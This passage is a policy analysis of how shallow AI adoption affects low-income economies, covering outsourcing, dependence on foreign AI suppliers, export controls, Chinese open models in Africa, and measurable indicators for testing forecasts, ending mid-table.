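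Evidence so far on whether AI will reduce outsourcing is mixed. The World Bank cites studies in which experienced workers used AI to do entry-level tasks that firms had sent to cheaper countries. But in October 2026 it reported that the South Asian industries most exposed to AI are attracting more foreign partners and becoming more closely tied to global supply chains. That doesn't fit a collapse in outsourcing, though contracts often run for years, which could delay a decline, and South Asia has far more experienced firms than Africa does.

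Exchange rates may make it harder for poor countries to sell services abroad. In the model that Cerutti and colleagues use, AI raises productivity a lot in American services that don't cross borders, such as schools and hospitals. The prices of these services fall, and the dollar loses value in real terms, most of all against the currencies of poor and emerging economies. A Kenyan call centre would then cost an American client more, even if AI did none of its work. This effect is modest in the model. But the model doesn't separately account for AI replacing outsourced workers, so its estimated gains for poor countries leave out that risk.

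The possible loss is large compared with the gains above, but only for countries that sell many services. If a country earns 3% of GDP from this kind of work and loses a third of it, GDP falls by about 1%. That loss equals most of the productivity gain in the IMF's high case and is twice the gain at 20% depth. A country that earns 0.2% of GDP this way would lose less than 0.1%. Most low-income economies are probably closer to the second case, while India, the Philippines and Kenya have more to lose.

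For the poorest countries, the bigger loss may be skilled service jobs that are never created. In what the World Bank calls "premature de-professionalization", these jobs would stop growing as a share of employment earlier, and at lower incomes, than they did in today's rich countries. Young people would then have less reason to pay for the education those jobs require. Shallow use at home makes this more likely, since a firm in Malawi that uses AI only for emails would be competing for contracts with foreign firms that run AI agents all day.

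## Would shallow use make low-income countries more or less dependent on foreign AI providers?

A country depends on foreign AI to the extent that it would be worse off if its suppliers withdrew, restricted or raised the price of their services. Low-income economies get nearly all their AI from abroad, but that alone doesn't make them dependent. For example, an island that imports all its diesel and champagne would be hurt much more by losing the diesel.

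By that definition, shallow use makes a country less dependent today. It also leaves the country with little bargaining power and few local suppliers, which would matter a lot if use deepened later.

### What comes from abroad

Governments that worry about this often talk of "sovereign AI". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a framework by Singh and Sengupta that divides it into data, computing, models and norms, and adds that a country can have more or less of each. For a poor country, payments also deserve a look of their own. Suppose a country has 15 million people with an average income of $800 a year, so its national income is $12 billion. It could depend on foreigners for:

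- Access to models. An AI company can stop serving the country, or the company's government can order it to stop.
- Computing capacity. Even a free open-weight model needs a computer to run on.
- Payments. AI companies mostly charge in dollars, which the country has to earn through exports. If 15,000 people subscribe at $20 a month, $3.6 million leaves the country each year, or 0.03% of its income.
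- Control over language, data and rules. A foreign company decides which languages its model handles well, where it stores people's conversations and which questions the model won't answer.

A country can lose control over its data even if its access to foreign AI is never interrupted, so an estimate of the losses from a cut-off doesn't cover everything on this list.

### What a cut-off would cost

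The loss from a cut-off depends on three things:

exposure = share of activity that relies on AI × foreign share of supply × difficulty of switching

Difficulty of switching runs from 0, where users move to another supplier at once and lose nothing, to 1, where the work stops. The result is roughly the share of output the country loses while the cut-off lasts. The figures below are invented.

| | Activity that relies on AI | Foreign share | Difficulty of switching | Exposure |
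|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow use | 1% | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Deep use | 20% | 100% | 0.6 | 12% |
| Deep use, half from local suppliers | 20% | 50% | 0.6 | 6% |
| Deep use, with a tested fallback | 20% | 100% | 0.2 | 4% |

If access were cut off for 19 days, as it was after the US order of June 2026, the deep user would lose about 0.6% of a year's output, 60 times as much as the shallow user's 0.01%.

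Switching providers is harder for a country that uses AI deeply, because its firms have connected a particular model to their software and records and trained staff around it, whereas a student who loses one chatbot can open another. The June order affected both kinds of user. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that firms that had built Anthropic's newest models into their production had work stop mid-task. Customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, so a contract with a second cloud company gave no protection.

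In the table, a tested fallback lowers exposure more than moving half of the supply to domestic providers, even though every supplier is still foreign. But the fallback has to be beyond the reach of any government order that cuts off the main supplier, so another American model is a poor fallback if Washington restricts all of them.

### Where low exposure is misleading

Some uses of AI make up a tiny share of GDP but have no substitute. In Uganda, a service called Sunflower gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. If it shut down, most of its users would have no agronomist to ask, so their difficulty of switching is close to 1.

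Cyber-attacks are another exception, because a country faces them however little AI its own firms use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite findings from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about a simulated attack on a company's network. The leading public models could do almost none of it at first, but a year and a half later they got through more than half. A full attempt cost about £65. A poor country's banks and mobile-money companies could face such attacks while another government's export rules keep the best defensive tools from them. Cheaper models would partly make up for this, because much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and deciding what to patch first, doesn't need the best ones.

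Shallow use also weakens a country's bargaining position. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes them reluctant to withdraw. That protects Germany much better than it protects a country that pays $3.6 million a year. Governments also grant exemptions selectively. Two weeks after the June order, Washington exempted certain trusted partners for the more specialised of the two models. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for its AI partnership with the United States. A small buyer has less to offer in such a deal. But there is also little to gain from threatening to cut off a country that hardly uses AI.

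### Why shallow use leaves no room for a local supplier

Suppose a company in the invented country wants to host an open-weight model on its own servers. Each server costs $400,000, lasts five years and handles 10,000 tokens a second, and customers pay $1 per million tokens. These are reasonable round guesses. The country has 750,000 AI users, who each use 16,000 tokens a month for chat. In the second case, one user in ten also runs ten agent jobs a month, at 2 million tokens each.

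| | Chat only | Chat and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a month | 12 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Servers, with room for busy hours and breakdowns | 3 | 115 |
| Price of the servers | $1.2 million | $46 million |
| Cost of the servers per month | $20,000 | $770,000 |
| Revenue per month | $12,000 | $1.5 million |

With chat alone, the company loses money even before it pays for power and staff. With agents, it could make a profit. The chat-only estimate is also too optimistic, because people can already chat with foreign services for free and would have no reason to pay.

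Judging by the same figures, a government or donor could keep basic chat running through any cut-off in a country with shallow use by buying three servers for $1.2 million, or 0.01% of the country's income. A country with deep use would need servers worth almost forty times as much.

### Where the computers and models are

The United States and China together host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, counting data centres of every kind, according to Microsoft. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' share of the computing power behind the most advanced AI at about 90%, citing the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

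Academic researchers have also mapped the AI chips that anyone can rent from public cloud companies. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises their census, which sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run existing models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Low-income economies together have under 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, so most of them must be in the last group. The census covers public clouds, so it would miss chips that governments and universities keep for themselves, though few low-income countries are likely to have many.

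A data centre inside a country can still be under foreign control. The Sovereign AI Index found that about 70% of national AI projects involve at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. Governments that build their own data centres to avoid American cloud companies usually still equip them with American chips.

AI models are as geographically concentrated as computers. The top fifty models in the Index all come from the United States or China. Microsoft's list of 200 models adds only France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel.

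Technical knowledge used to come from many more places. *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) measured how much sixteen lower-middle-income countries, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and Senegal, relied on the United States and China for AI through trade, research and answers to programmers' questions. It included no low-income countries because the data didn't cover any.

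| Channel | From the United States | From China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign content in exports, 2020 | 1.1% of exports | 4.6% of exports |
| Partners on AI research papers, 2021–2023 | 7% of papers | 5.5% of papers |
| Answers to AI questions on Stack Overflow, 2019–2021 | 17.3% of answers | 1% of answers |

(These are averages across the countries with data. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions.)

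The trade figures cover all goods, and in Cambodia and Vietnam, where Chinese content is highest, much of it is parts for factories to assemble. Chinese AI could later spread through these trade links, but the figures don't show that either country relies on it now. The Stack Overflow figures are better evidence. Fewer than one in five answers came from the United States, and very few came from China. The number of answered questions dropped after 2022, which Andersson Lipcsey thinks may be because programmers started asking ChatGPT. If so, AI has made the supply of technical help more concentrated. In 2020 a Nigerian programmer with an AI question had a 28% chance of getting the answer from the United States, while one who asks ChatGPT today gets every answer from an American company.

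### Chinese models in Africa

DeepSeek offers an alternative to the American companies, and it has already spread further in Africa than in most other regions. Microsoft notes that DeepSeek use is highest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, which American companies mostly don't serve. People in most African countries can also use ChatGPT, so price and promotion probably matter more there.

Developers have also taken up other Chinese models. Sunflower, the Ugandan farm adviser, runs on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. According to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), Sunflower's developers also tested models from Meta and Google, and Qwen handled the local languages better. This is direct evidence that a low-income country like Uganda can adapt an imported model to languages its makers had little reason to support.

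In Kenya, the entrepreneur Sentai Simons built a search tool for about a million legal documents on a Chinese model. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026) cites a New York Times report in which Simons puts the cost at about $25,000, compared with more than $1 million for an American commercial model such as Claude. That fortyfold difference is one developer's estimate, and by Mozilla's figures the best open model costs only 40% less than the leading closed one, so most of the saving must come from something else, such as using a smaller model. Some African developers told the newspaper that using an American model is like renting a house, while using a Chinese one is like owning a home.

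Countries that have their own AI models still need computing infrastructure to run them. Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) quotes Michael Michie, who runs a Kenyan AI company, as saying that Chinese models are easier to run on the few AI chips the country has. Kenya's government uses a data centre that Huawei built with Chinese loans, and the country's mobile-money system, M-Pesa, also runs on Huawei technology. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in the story, but the allAfrica report, from France's public broadcaster RFI, describes the same shift to Chinese models and adds that it doesn't end Africa's technological dependence.

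Dependence is much smaller, though, for a model that a developer has already downloaded. Qwen's maker can't switch off Sunflower, for example. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that this is much of the appeal of open models since the June order, because no country can suddenly ban their use.

Woodward and Rogoyski are less sure. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could decide to keep its companies' next models closed. They advise countries to store copies of the models they rely on and to have the means to run them. Storing them is easy. Simons's legal system takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need around 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, which also fits on a portable drive, but running it takes a rack of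 expensive chips.

### What Washington and Beijing allow

The United States promotes AI exports while restricting who can use the most advanced parts of the technology. The Commerce Department has chosen a first set of 33 export packages assembled by groups of companies, and said in mid-November 2026 that it would open applications for particular deals on 30 November, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Companies apply on the basis of demand they have already identified in a foreign market. That probably favours countries that already use a lot of AI, since a government that spends almost nothing on it has little demand to identify. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If it does, it will bring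 low-income countries very little.

The restrictions apply mainly to chips. On 15 November BIS (2026), the bureau that runs American export controls, issued a rule meant to stop customers from evading chip bans by renting chips remotely in a third country. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to independent data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. China is the obvious target, but the embargo list has long included some of the poorest countries, among them the Central African Republic, the DRC, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. Few companies were planning AI data centres there, so the immediate loss is small, but the rule makes it harder to build local capacity in places that have none.

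Access to the models themselves is less certain. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the June order was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The government lifted it within weeks, but NCUSCR, an American non-profit that works on relations with China, reports that lawmakers and regulators are still considering licences and other limits on foreign access.

China published its own draft controls on 16 October 2026. They would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited items include technology that hardly any African customer would want, namely the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence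 or core government work.

The restricted list matters more. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports how the draft treats the different ways of getting a Chinese model:

| How a customer gets the AI | Treatment in the Chinese draft |
|---|---|
| Uses a website or app | Outside the controls |
| Connects through a programming interface | Outside the controls |
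| Uses technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Receives restricted technology in a new open-source export | Simplified licence |
| Has a restricted model deployed abroad | Covered by the controls |

China's draft controls on AI technologies would not affect a Ugandan developer who has downloaded Qwen. But if a ministry wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted model on the ministry's computers, the company would need a licence from Beijing. The draft therefore restricts the kind of installation that a foreign government would control most, but not the services it controls least. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out. The exemption for public technology covers a model only once it is public,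 so it protects existing open models better than future ones.

### Who is helping governments, and where

AI companies also deal directly with governments. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, names the first partners in the education branch of OpenAI for Countries: Estonia, the United Arab Emirates, Greece, Jordan, Slovakia, Kazakhstan, Trinidad and Tobago, and a body representing Italian universities. None is a low-income economy. Rwanda is one, and in November 2025 it agreed to work with Anthropic and the African training company ALX on a study assistant built on Claude. Rwanda has also worked with Singapore on an AI playbook for small states.

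Such programmes bring training and cheap access, but they tie a school system to one supplier. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes companies selling governments "sovereignty-as-a-service", in which a foreign company provides the local data centre or national model meant to reduce reliance on foreign companies.

Projects to build computing capacity in Africa have mostly gone to the continent's richer countries. Cassava Technologies, an African data-centre and telecoms company, announced in 2025 that it would install Nvidia's AI chips in South Africa and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. All five countries are middle-income. Kenya is also planning a geothermal-powered data-centre campus with foreign partners. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion Africa-wide fund for AI. At the costs Woodward and Rogoyski give, that would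 pay for 1.5 gigawatts of data centres.

Regional sharing would leave fewer servers idle, since ten countries with shallow use could keep one shared backup system busier than ten separate ones. It would also mean trusting a neighbour's government and power grid instead of Washington's, and some countries would not prefer that.

### Build at home or import and adapt?

The June 2026 order strengthened the case for national capacity by showing that a supplier's government can withdraw a model within days, and that neither the customer nor the company can do anything about it. Supporters of national capacity can also point to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny the service. That possibility led Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

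The cost of doing the same in AI is out of proportion for a poor country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size for developing leading models, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. That is between a quarter and two fifths of a year's income for the invented country above, and the chips lose their value quickly. They conclude that countries starting from nothing should give up on training leading models and aim for cheaper kinds of control:

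| Kind of control | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Computers at home to run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| An open model adapted to national languages | Under $10 million each |
| People who can test and run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Laws on data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest |

Most defenders of national capacity would accept this list, so much of the dispute is about how many computers a country should own. On that question, the case for importing is strong. A country with shallow use can't keep a large data centre busy, and spending $46 million on servers leaves less for electricity, connections and teachers, the lack of which holds AI use back. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, argues that countries will fall behind mainly by failing to use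 the AI that is available, rather than by failing to build their own.

The best argument for building local capacity is that a country learns to use AI well by adapting it, which requires some local computing and people with steady work. Ugandan developers were able to build Sunflower because they could compare several models and retrain one. If every ministry buys a finished foreign service, nobody learns to judge whether it works, and the country can't switch when the price goes up. This argument supports spending on engineers more than on chips, though engineers tend to leave if they have no chips to work with.

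Satellite navigation is also a somewhat encouraging precedent for importers. Most low-income countries never built a system of their own, and most phones sold today pick up signals from American, European, Russian and Chinese satellites. Competition between the big powers made poor countries less dependent at no cost to them. Competition between Chinese and American AI models could do the same, and John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's ICT ministry, has said that African countries want to use both. This works as long as the two governments don't restrict access at the same time. Satellite signals are also free to receive and nearly interchangeable, but a firm that runs agents on one model has to test and adjust them before it can switch to another. Importing from both countries is therefore safest while use is shallow, and it gets harder as use deepens unless firms keep a second model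 working all along.

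## Which measurements would show the forecasts right or wrong?

Most forecasts about AI in poor countries don't give a number or a date, so almost any outcome would fit them. A forecast can be shown wrong only if it specifies a quantity, a data source, a date and a threshold.

For the number of users, the quantity can be the share of working-age people who use AI in the Global South divided by the share in the North. Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026 give 16.2 ÷ 28.8 = 0.56. The three forecasts then become statements about the fourth quarter of 2028:

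- **Persistent gap:** the ratio is between 0.50 and 0.65.
- **Catch-up:** the ratio is above 0.65.
- **Widening:** the ratio is below 0.50.

The upper threshold comes from the curves fitted earlier to Microsoft's data. If the South is 2.1 years behind the North but heading for the same ceiling, the ratio would reach about 0.69 at the end of 2028 and 0.80 at the end of 2030. If the South's ceiling is lower, the ratio would stay at 0.57. The lower threshold marks a fall of about a tenth, which is far more than the ratio has moved so far, and is not based on a fitted curve.

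If the South climbs slowly towards the same ceiling, it would reach only 0.58 in 2028 and 0.64 in 2030. The test, like any that ends in 2030, would then show a persistent gap even though the South would eventually catch up.

The conditions attached to many forecasts need numbers too. The World Bank's hopes depend partly on governments improving connectivity, which a forecaster could define as raising the share of people online in low-income economies from 23% to 35% by 2030. The forecast would be wrong if the share reached 35% and AI use didn't catch up, but untested if the share fell short.

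### What makes a test fair

A ratio is a better test than a gap in percentage points, because on the late-start curve the gap keeps growing until 2028 even while the South catches up. But ratios can mislead when the numbers are tiny. In low-income countries, about half a million new users were enough to more than double the share of internet users on ChatGPT, so it's best to report the level alongside the ratio.

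The source also has to stay the same. Liu and colleagues' figures for April 2025, based on data from the web-traffic company Semrush, imply that internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT about 23 times as often as those in low-income countries. Mahler and colleagues, also using Semrush data, put the ratio at nearly 50 for May 2025. Use can't have shifted that much in a month. Liu and colleagues warn that Semrush sometimes revises its estimates of past traffic, and a revision that hardly matters for France could double or halve the estimate for Chad.

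Press accounts also introduce errors. For the United Arab Emirates in the second quarter of 2026, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1%, and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives 73.3%. The lower figure matches Microsoft's for March, so it is probably out of date. Forecasters should name Microsoft's own report as the source for judging their forecasts.

Microsoft's measure may have changed as well. It counts people who used AI "during the reported period", which was half a year in the report on 2025 (Microsoft 2026). Microsoft now reports every quarter, as its president Brad Smith mentioned on Tools and Weapons. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a year is less likely to be counted in a quarter than in half a year. If occasional users are more common in the South, the switch alone would lower the ratio, and it might explain all of the slight fall since 2025.

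The data have a worse problem for the poorest countries. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), Microsoft gives some countries a regional average because it has too little data to estimate them separately. A rise in Kenya or Ghana could therefore raise the figure for a country where AI use had not changed. A test of forecasts for low-income economies should include only countries with their own estimates and use the same countries throughout.

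Following the same users over time would show whether their use is deepening, because average use per person can fall while everyone uses AI more. Suppose a country has 100 ChatGPT users who each make 12 visits a month. A year later, those 100 people make 15 visits each, and 200 newcomers make 4 each. The average has dropped from 12 to 7.7, which looks like shallower use, although no one has cut back.

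Companies can group users by the month they joined, then compare each group's use with its own past use and with that of groups in other countries that joined equally long ago. People who quit have to stay in the group and count as zero. Otherwise a tool that three quarters of its users abandon will seem to have very loyal users. The teachers' chatbot in Sierra Leone would have given that impression if its evaluators had looked only at those who stayed. OpenAI could do this now, since it already compares how many messages people send with how many they sent in their first four weeks.

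Web traffic and computer records miss much of the AI that people in poor countries are most likely to use. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes several such tools. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call. Nuru diagnoses crop diseases on a phone that is offline. PROMPTS answers mothers' questions by text message in Swahili, using an adapted open-weight model on its own server.

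More than 3 million people have enrolled in PROMPTS, over four times as many as used ChatGPT in all low-income countries in April 2025. Many of them may only receive messages, and the World Bank's evidence on the service comes from Kenya, a lower-middle-income country. But one similar service in Ethiopia or the DRC could greatly increase the number of AI users in low-income economies without appearing in any of the usual data.

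### Ten indicators

In the last three columns of the table, the value before the semicolon is for the end of 2028 and the value after it is for the end of 2030. A single value applies to both dates. "× first" means a multiple of the first ratio that anyone publishes.

| Indicator | Who publishes it, and how often | Latest value | Persistent gap | Catch-up | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breadth:** share of working-age people using AI, South ÷ North | Microsoft, quarterly | 0.56 (second quarter of 2026) | 0.50–0.65; 0.45–0.70 | above 0.65; above 0.70 | below 0.50; below 0.45 |
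| **Breadth:** the same share in low-income economies alone | Microsoft, by country, with no group average | about 5% in many | 7–10%; 8–15% | above 10%; above 15% | below 7%; below 8% |
| **Depth:** reasoning tokens per resident, low- ÷ high-income | No one; AI companies have the data | none | 0.7–1.5 × first; 0.5–2 × first | above 1.5 × first; above 2 × first | below 0.7 × first; below 0.5 × first |
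| **Depth:** share of tokens used through agents and programming interfaces, low- ÷ high-income | No one; AI companies have the data | none | as above | as above | as above |
| **Depth:** share of working hours spent using AI, low-income country ÷ US | Academic surveys in the US only | none | as above | as above | as above |
| **Depth:** share of firms with AI agents or AI-automated processes, six developing countries ÷ US | World Bank, once so far | 0.42 (2026) | 0.32–0.55; 0.30–0.60 | above 0.55; above 0.60 | below 0.32; below 0.30 |
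| **Productivity:** gain in firms that adopt AI, low-income ÷ Europe | Researchers, irregularly | 4% in Europe; none for low-income | 0.1–0.5 | above 0.5 | below 0.1 |
| **Productivity:** share of a field trial's gain that remains a year later | Researchers, irregularly | none | 25–50% | above 50% | below 25% |
| **Dependence:** payments abroad for AI, as a share of GDP | No one separately | none | 0.03–0.10%; 0.03–0.15% | above 0.10%; above 0.15% | below 0.03% |
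| **Dependence:** low-income economies' share of world data-centre capacity | World Bank, irregularly | under 0.1% (June 2025) | under 0.2%; under 0.5% | above 0.2%; above 0.5% | same as persistent gap |

Six of the ten measurements have no figures yet for low-income economies, so their thresholds are judgements. A forecaster should revise each threshold only once, when the first figure comes out.

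The thresholds for users in low-income economies come from the same curves as the first row. The share of users there is 5%, about 17% of the North's share. If that ratio stayed the same, the share would be 8% at the end of 2028 and 10% at the end of 2030. If these countries instead followed the North's curve about six years behind, it would be 12% and 21% on those dates. The 21% is close to the 23% of people who are online there today, so catching up by 2030 also requires many more people to get online.

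Low-income countries may catch up in one group of rows and not in another. The number of users could converge while the use of agents spreads much faster in rich countries, as the history of earlier technologies suggests. A forecaster who says only that "the gap" will close or widen could then claim success either way, so forecasters should state which rows each forecast covers.

### Measuring depth

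OpenAI's reasoning tokens are the best raw material for a measure of depth, but the company divides them by the wrong number of people. What matters for a country is

tokens per resident = tokens per subscriber × subscribers per resident

plus whatever non-subscribers use. OpenAI publishes a ranking based on the first term, for 70 or so countries with the most ChatGPT users. It doesn't publish the second term, which is where a poor country would fall behind. OpenAI could settle the question with two numbers per income group, and it wouldn't need to reveal figures for any single country.

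ChatGPT tokens alone would still miss programmers and firms that connect a model directly to their software. OpenAI's figures exclude them, along with users of its most expensive individual plan, and so miss many of the heaviest users. The table therefore has a separate row for agents and programming interfaces. Hosting companies would also need to report usage, or the count would miss firms that run open-weight models.

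The World Bank already has one good measure of how deeply firms use AI. In its 2026 survey, it asked firms with five or more workers whether they used an AI chatbot, and whether they used AI agents or automated a process with AI.

| Firms that use | US | Six developing countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% | 0.71 |
| Agents or automated processes, 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% | 0.57 |
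| Chatbots, 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% | 0.53 |
| Agents or automated processes, 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% | 0.33 |

The ratio is lower for deeper uses and for larger firms. A survey that asked only about chatbots in small firms would have found that developing countries had mostly caught up, even though their larger firms, where most deep use happens, were far behind.

The six countries are India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, none of which is low-income. The American sample is also small, at 392 firms. If we treat it as a simple random sample, the true American share for agents and automated processes could be anywhere from about 20% to 28%, which makes the overall ratio of 0.42 uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction. The thresholds in the table are far apart because a second survey could easily find a ratio of 0.48 even if the true ratio had not changed.

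Even this question doesn't show whether a firm relies on AI. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mainly by hand use AI in some form, mostly chatbots on a phone. Cirera and colleagues asked firms which method they used *most* for each task, and the same question would work here. A firm should count as using AI in a main process only if it does most of its bookkeeping, ordering or customer service with AI.

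The share of working hours spent using AI has not yet been measured in low-income economies. It is the hardest of these measures to ask about, because people are bad at remembering how long they spent on something. Short diaries covering a single day work better than questions about a typical month.

### Measuring productivity

GDP growth is a poor test of these forecasts. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI raises the potential growth of emerging and developing economies in the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year. Potential growth is an estimate of how fast an economy could grow, not something observed directly. A drought or a fall in the copper price can move a low-income country's actual growth by several points, enough to hide a gain of 0.8 points.

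Surveys of firms are more useful if they return to the same firms. In the six developing countries, more productive firms are more likely to use AI, so a single survey would find AI users ahead even if AI had not raised their productivity. The World Bank cites a study of 12,000 European firms that found AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average between 2019 and 2024. A similar study in a low-income economy would fill the empty cell in the table, and a follow-up survey after two years would be enough for a first attempt.

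The best evidence for large gains in poor countries comes from field trials, none of which has followed people for a year. Google and Fab AI could test the Sierra Leonean pupils again, if the comparison classrooms haven't started using Gemini since. If pupils kept more than half the gain, that would be good evidence that modest use has lasting benefits. If they lost most of it, the case for large benefits from a little AI would be much weaker.

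Measurement is further behind in health. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Governments are running many pilots, but the World Bank said when it announced the report that knowing which ones deliver results is harder than running them.

The trials in this row are the measurement least connected to a forecast. A trial shows what AI can do when someone organises its use, so it tests whether a gap in use would matter. But a country could have ten successful trials and still hardly use AI.

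### Measuring dependence

Central banks generally record payments abroad under broad headings such as computer services, which mix AI subscriptions with other services such as web hosting and accounting software. Tax offices may have better data. Uganda, for example, charges VAT on digital services from abroad, so its tax office should know roughly what registered foreign companies sell there.

The thresholds come from the invented country in the discussion of dependence, where 15,000 subscribers paid foreign companies 0.03% of national income. If one AI user in ten also ran agents, as in the example of a local hosting company, and bought the tokens abroad at the same price, the bill would be $18 million a year, or 0.15%. This is a weak basis for the thresholds, and if the price per token fell, spending would understate how deeply the country used AI.

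Higher payments can mean deeper use, more dependence or both, so this number is useful only alongside the rows on depth. A rise in both payments and agent use suggests that firms find AI worth buying, but if payments rise while use stays flat, that suggests suppliers have raised their prices.

The table leaves out the foreign share of AI use because it would be near 100% under all three forecasts, at least until 2030. It is also hard to define, since counting by the model's origin would class Sunflower, the Ugandan farm adviser, as foreign even though the Chinese company behind its model can't switch it off. A more useful figure would be the share of use that would continue for a month if every foreign company and government withdrew its services. Governments could estimate this for hospitals, banks and mobile-money companies by asking each one what it would do in that case.

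Mahler and colleagues report that the United States has 20,000 times as many servers per person as low-income countries. Domestic computing capacity in low-income countries is already so small that it could not fall noticeably, even if the gap widened. Because firms can use computers abroad, AI use can catch up without servers catching up. This row therefore tests only whether countries are gaining the means to cope with losing access to those computers.

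### Official statistics on the way

The World Bank's survey is the most useful new source on firms in developing countries. It covers 3,813 firms in the six countries, and the Bank has published the firm-level data, so others can recalculate the results with their own definitions. The next step is to add the same questions to the Bank's regular Enterprise Surveys, which already cover low-income countries such as Rwanda.

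That would still leave out most workers, because the survey covers only formal firms with at least five workers. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Household surveys can reach the workers the firm survey misses, because they ask people about their work whether or not they have an employer.

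The ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, publishes the guidelines that many national statistical offices follow when they ask households about the internet. The 2020 edition of its manual came out two years before ChatGPT, so offices that follow that edition ask about email and online calls but not about AI chatbots. A standard AI question from the ITU would probably do more than anything else to make figures comparable between countries, since each country wouldn't have to write its own.

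Surveys in low-income countries could copy those of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which asks firms about AI every year and began asking individuals about generative AI in 2025. The questions would need changes, because someone who gets farming advice by phone may not know that a computer is answering. The survey should ask about the service and leave the interviewer to work out whether it uses AI.

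The World Bank also helps countries including Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda survey the same households every few years. Adding two or three questions on AI would show who starts using it, who stops and whether use deepens, without the selection problem in company data.

National accounts data on AI will take longer to arrive. The 2025 revision of the international rules for calculating GDP identifies AI separately within software, but countries aren't due to adopt them until around 2030, and statistical offices in poor countries often take longer. The new category would also mainly capture AI that firms own, and miss many of the monthly subscriptions that most users in poor countries would have.

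Most of this will come too late for the 2028 test. Until then, Microsoft's series is the only one in the table that is both regular and broad. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that it covers 147 economies. Microsoft released its second-quarter figures on 21 September, twelve weeks after the quarter ended. On that schedule, the figures for the fourth quarter of 2028 should appear around March 2029. The company expects to add other indicators over time, which would help as long as it keeps publishing the current one.

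### How to revise a probability

To estimate the probability that the ratio of Southern to Northern use will be above 0.65 in the fourth quarter of 2028, a forecaster can first assign a probability to each of the three stories. The ratio has hardly moved over four readings, so reasonable starting values are 50% for a persistent gap, 30% for catch-up and 20% for widening.

The next step is to estimate the chance that the statement is true under each story. Suppose it is 80% if the South is catching up, since the curve predicts 0.69 but could be wrong, 5% if the gap is persistent, and 0% if the gap is widening.

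0.30 × 80% + 0.50 × 5% + 0.20 × 0% = 26.5%, or about 27%

Suppose Microsoft reports a ratio of 0.60 for the second quarter of 2027. The late-start curve predicts 0.62 for that quarter and the lower-ceiling curve predicts 0.57. A decline steep enough to end below 0.50 in late 2028 would put the ratio at about 0.53. The forecaster also needs to estimate how far a reading might fall from each prediction, and a standard deviation of 0.03 is sensible. The four readings so far have varied by much less, but the curves are uncertain and Microsoft may change its method.

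Each forecast's fit to the new reading of 0.60 is the height, at 0.60, of a bell curve centered on its prediction. That height is exp(−½ × (distance ÷ 0.03)²), where distance is the gap between the prediction and 0.60, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Story | Probability before | Predicted ratio | Fit with 0.60 | Before × fit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up | 30% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 43% |
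| Persistent gap | 50% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.303 | 54% |
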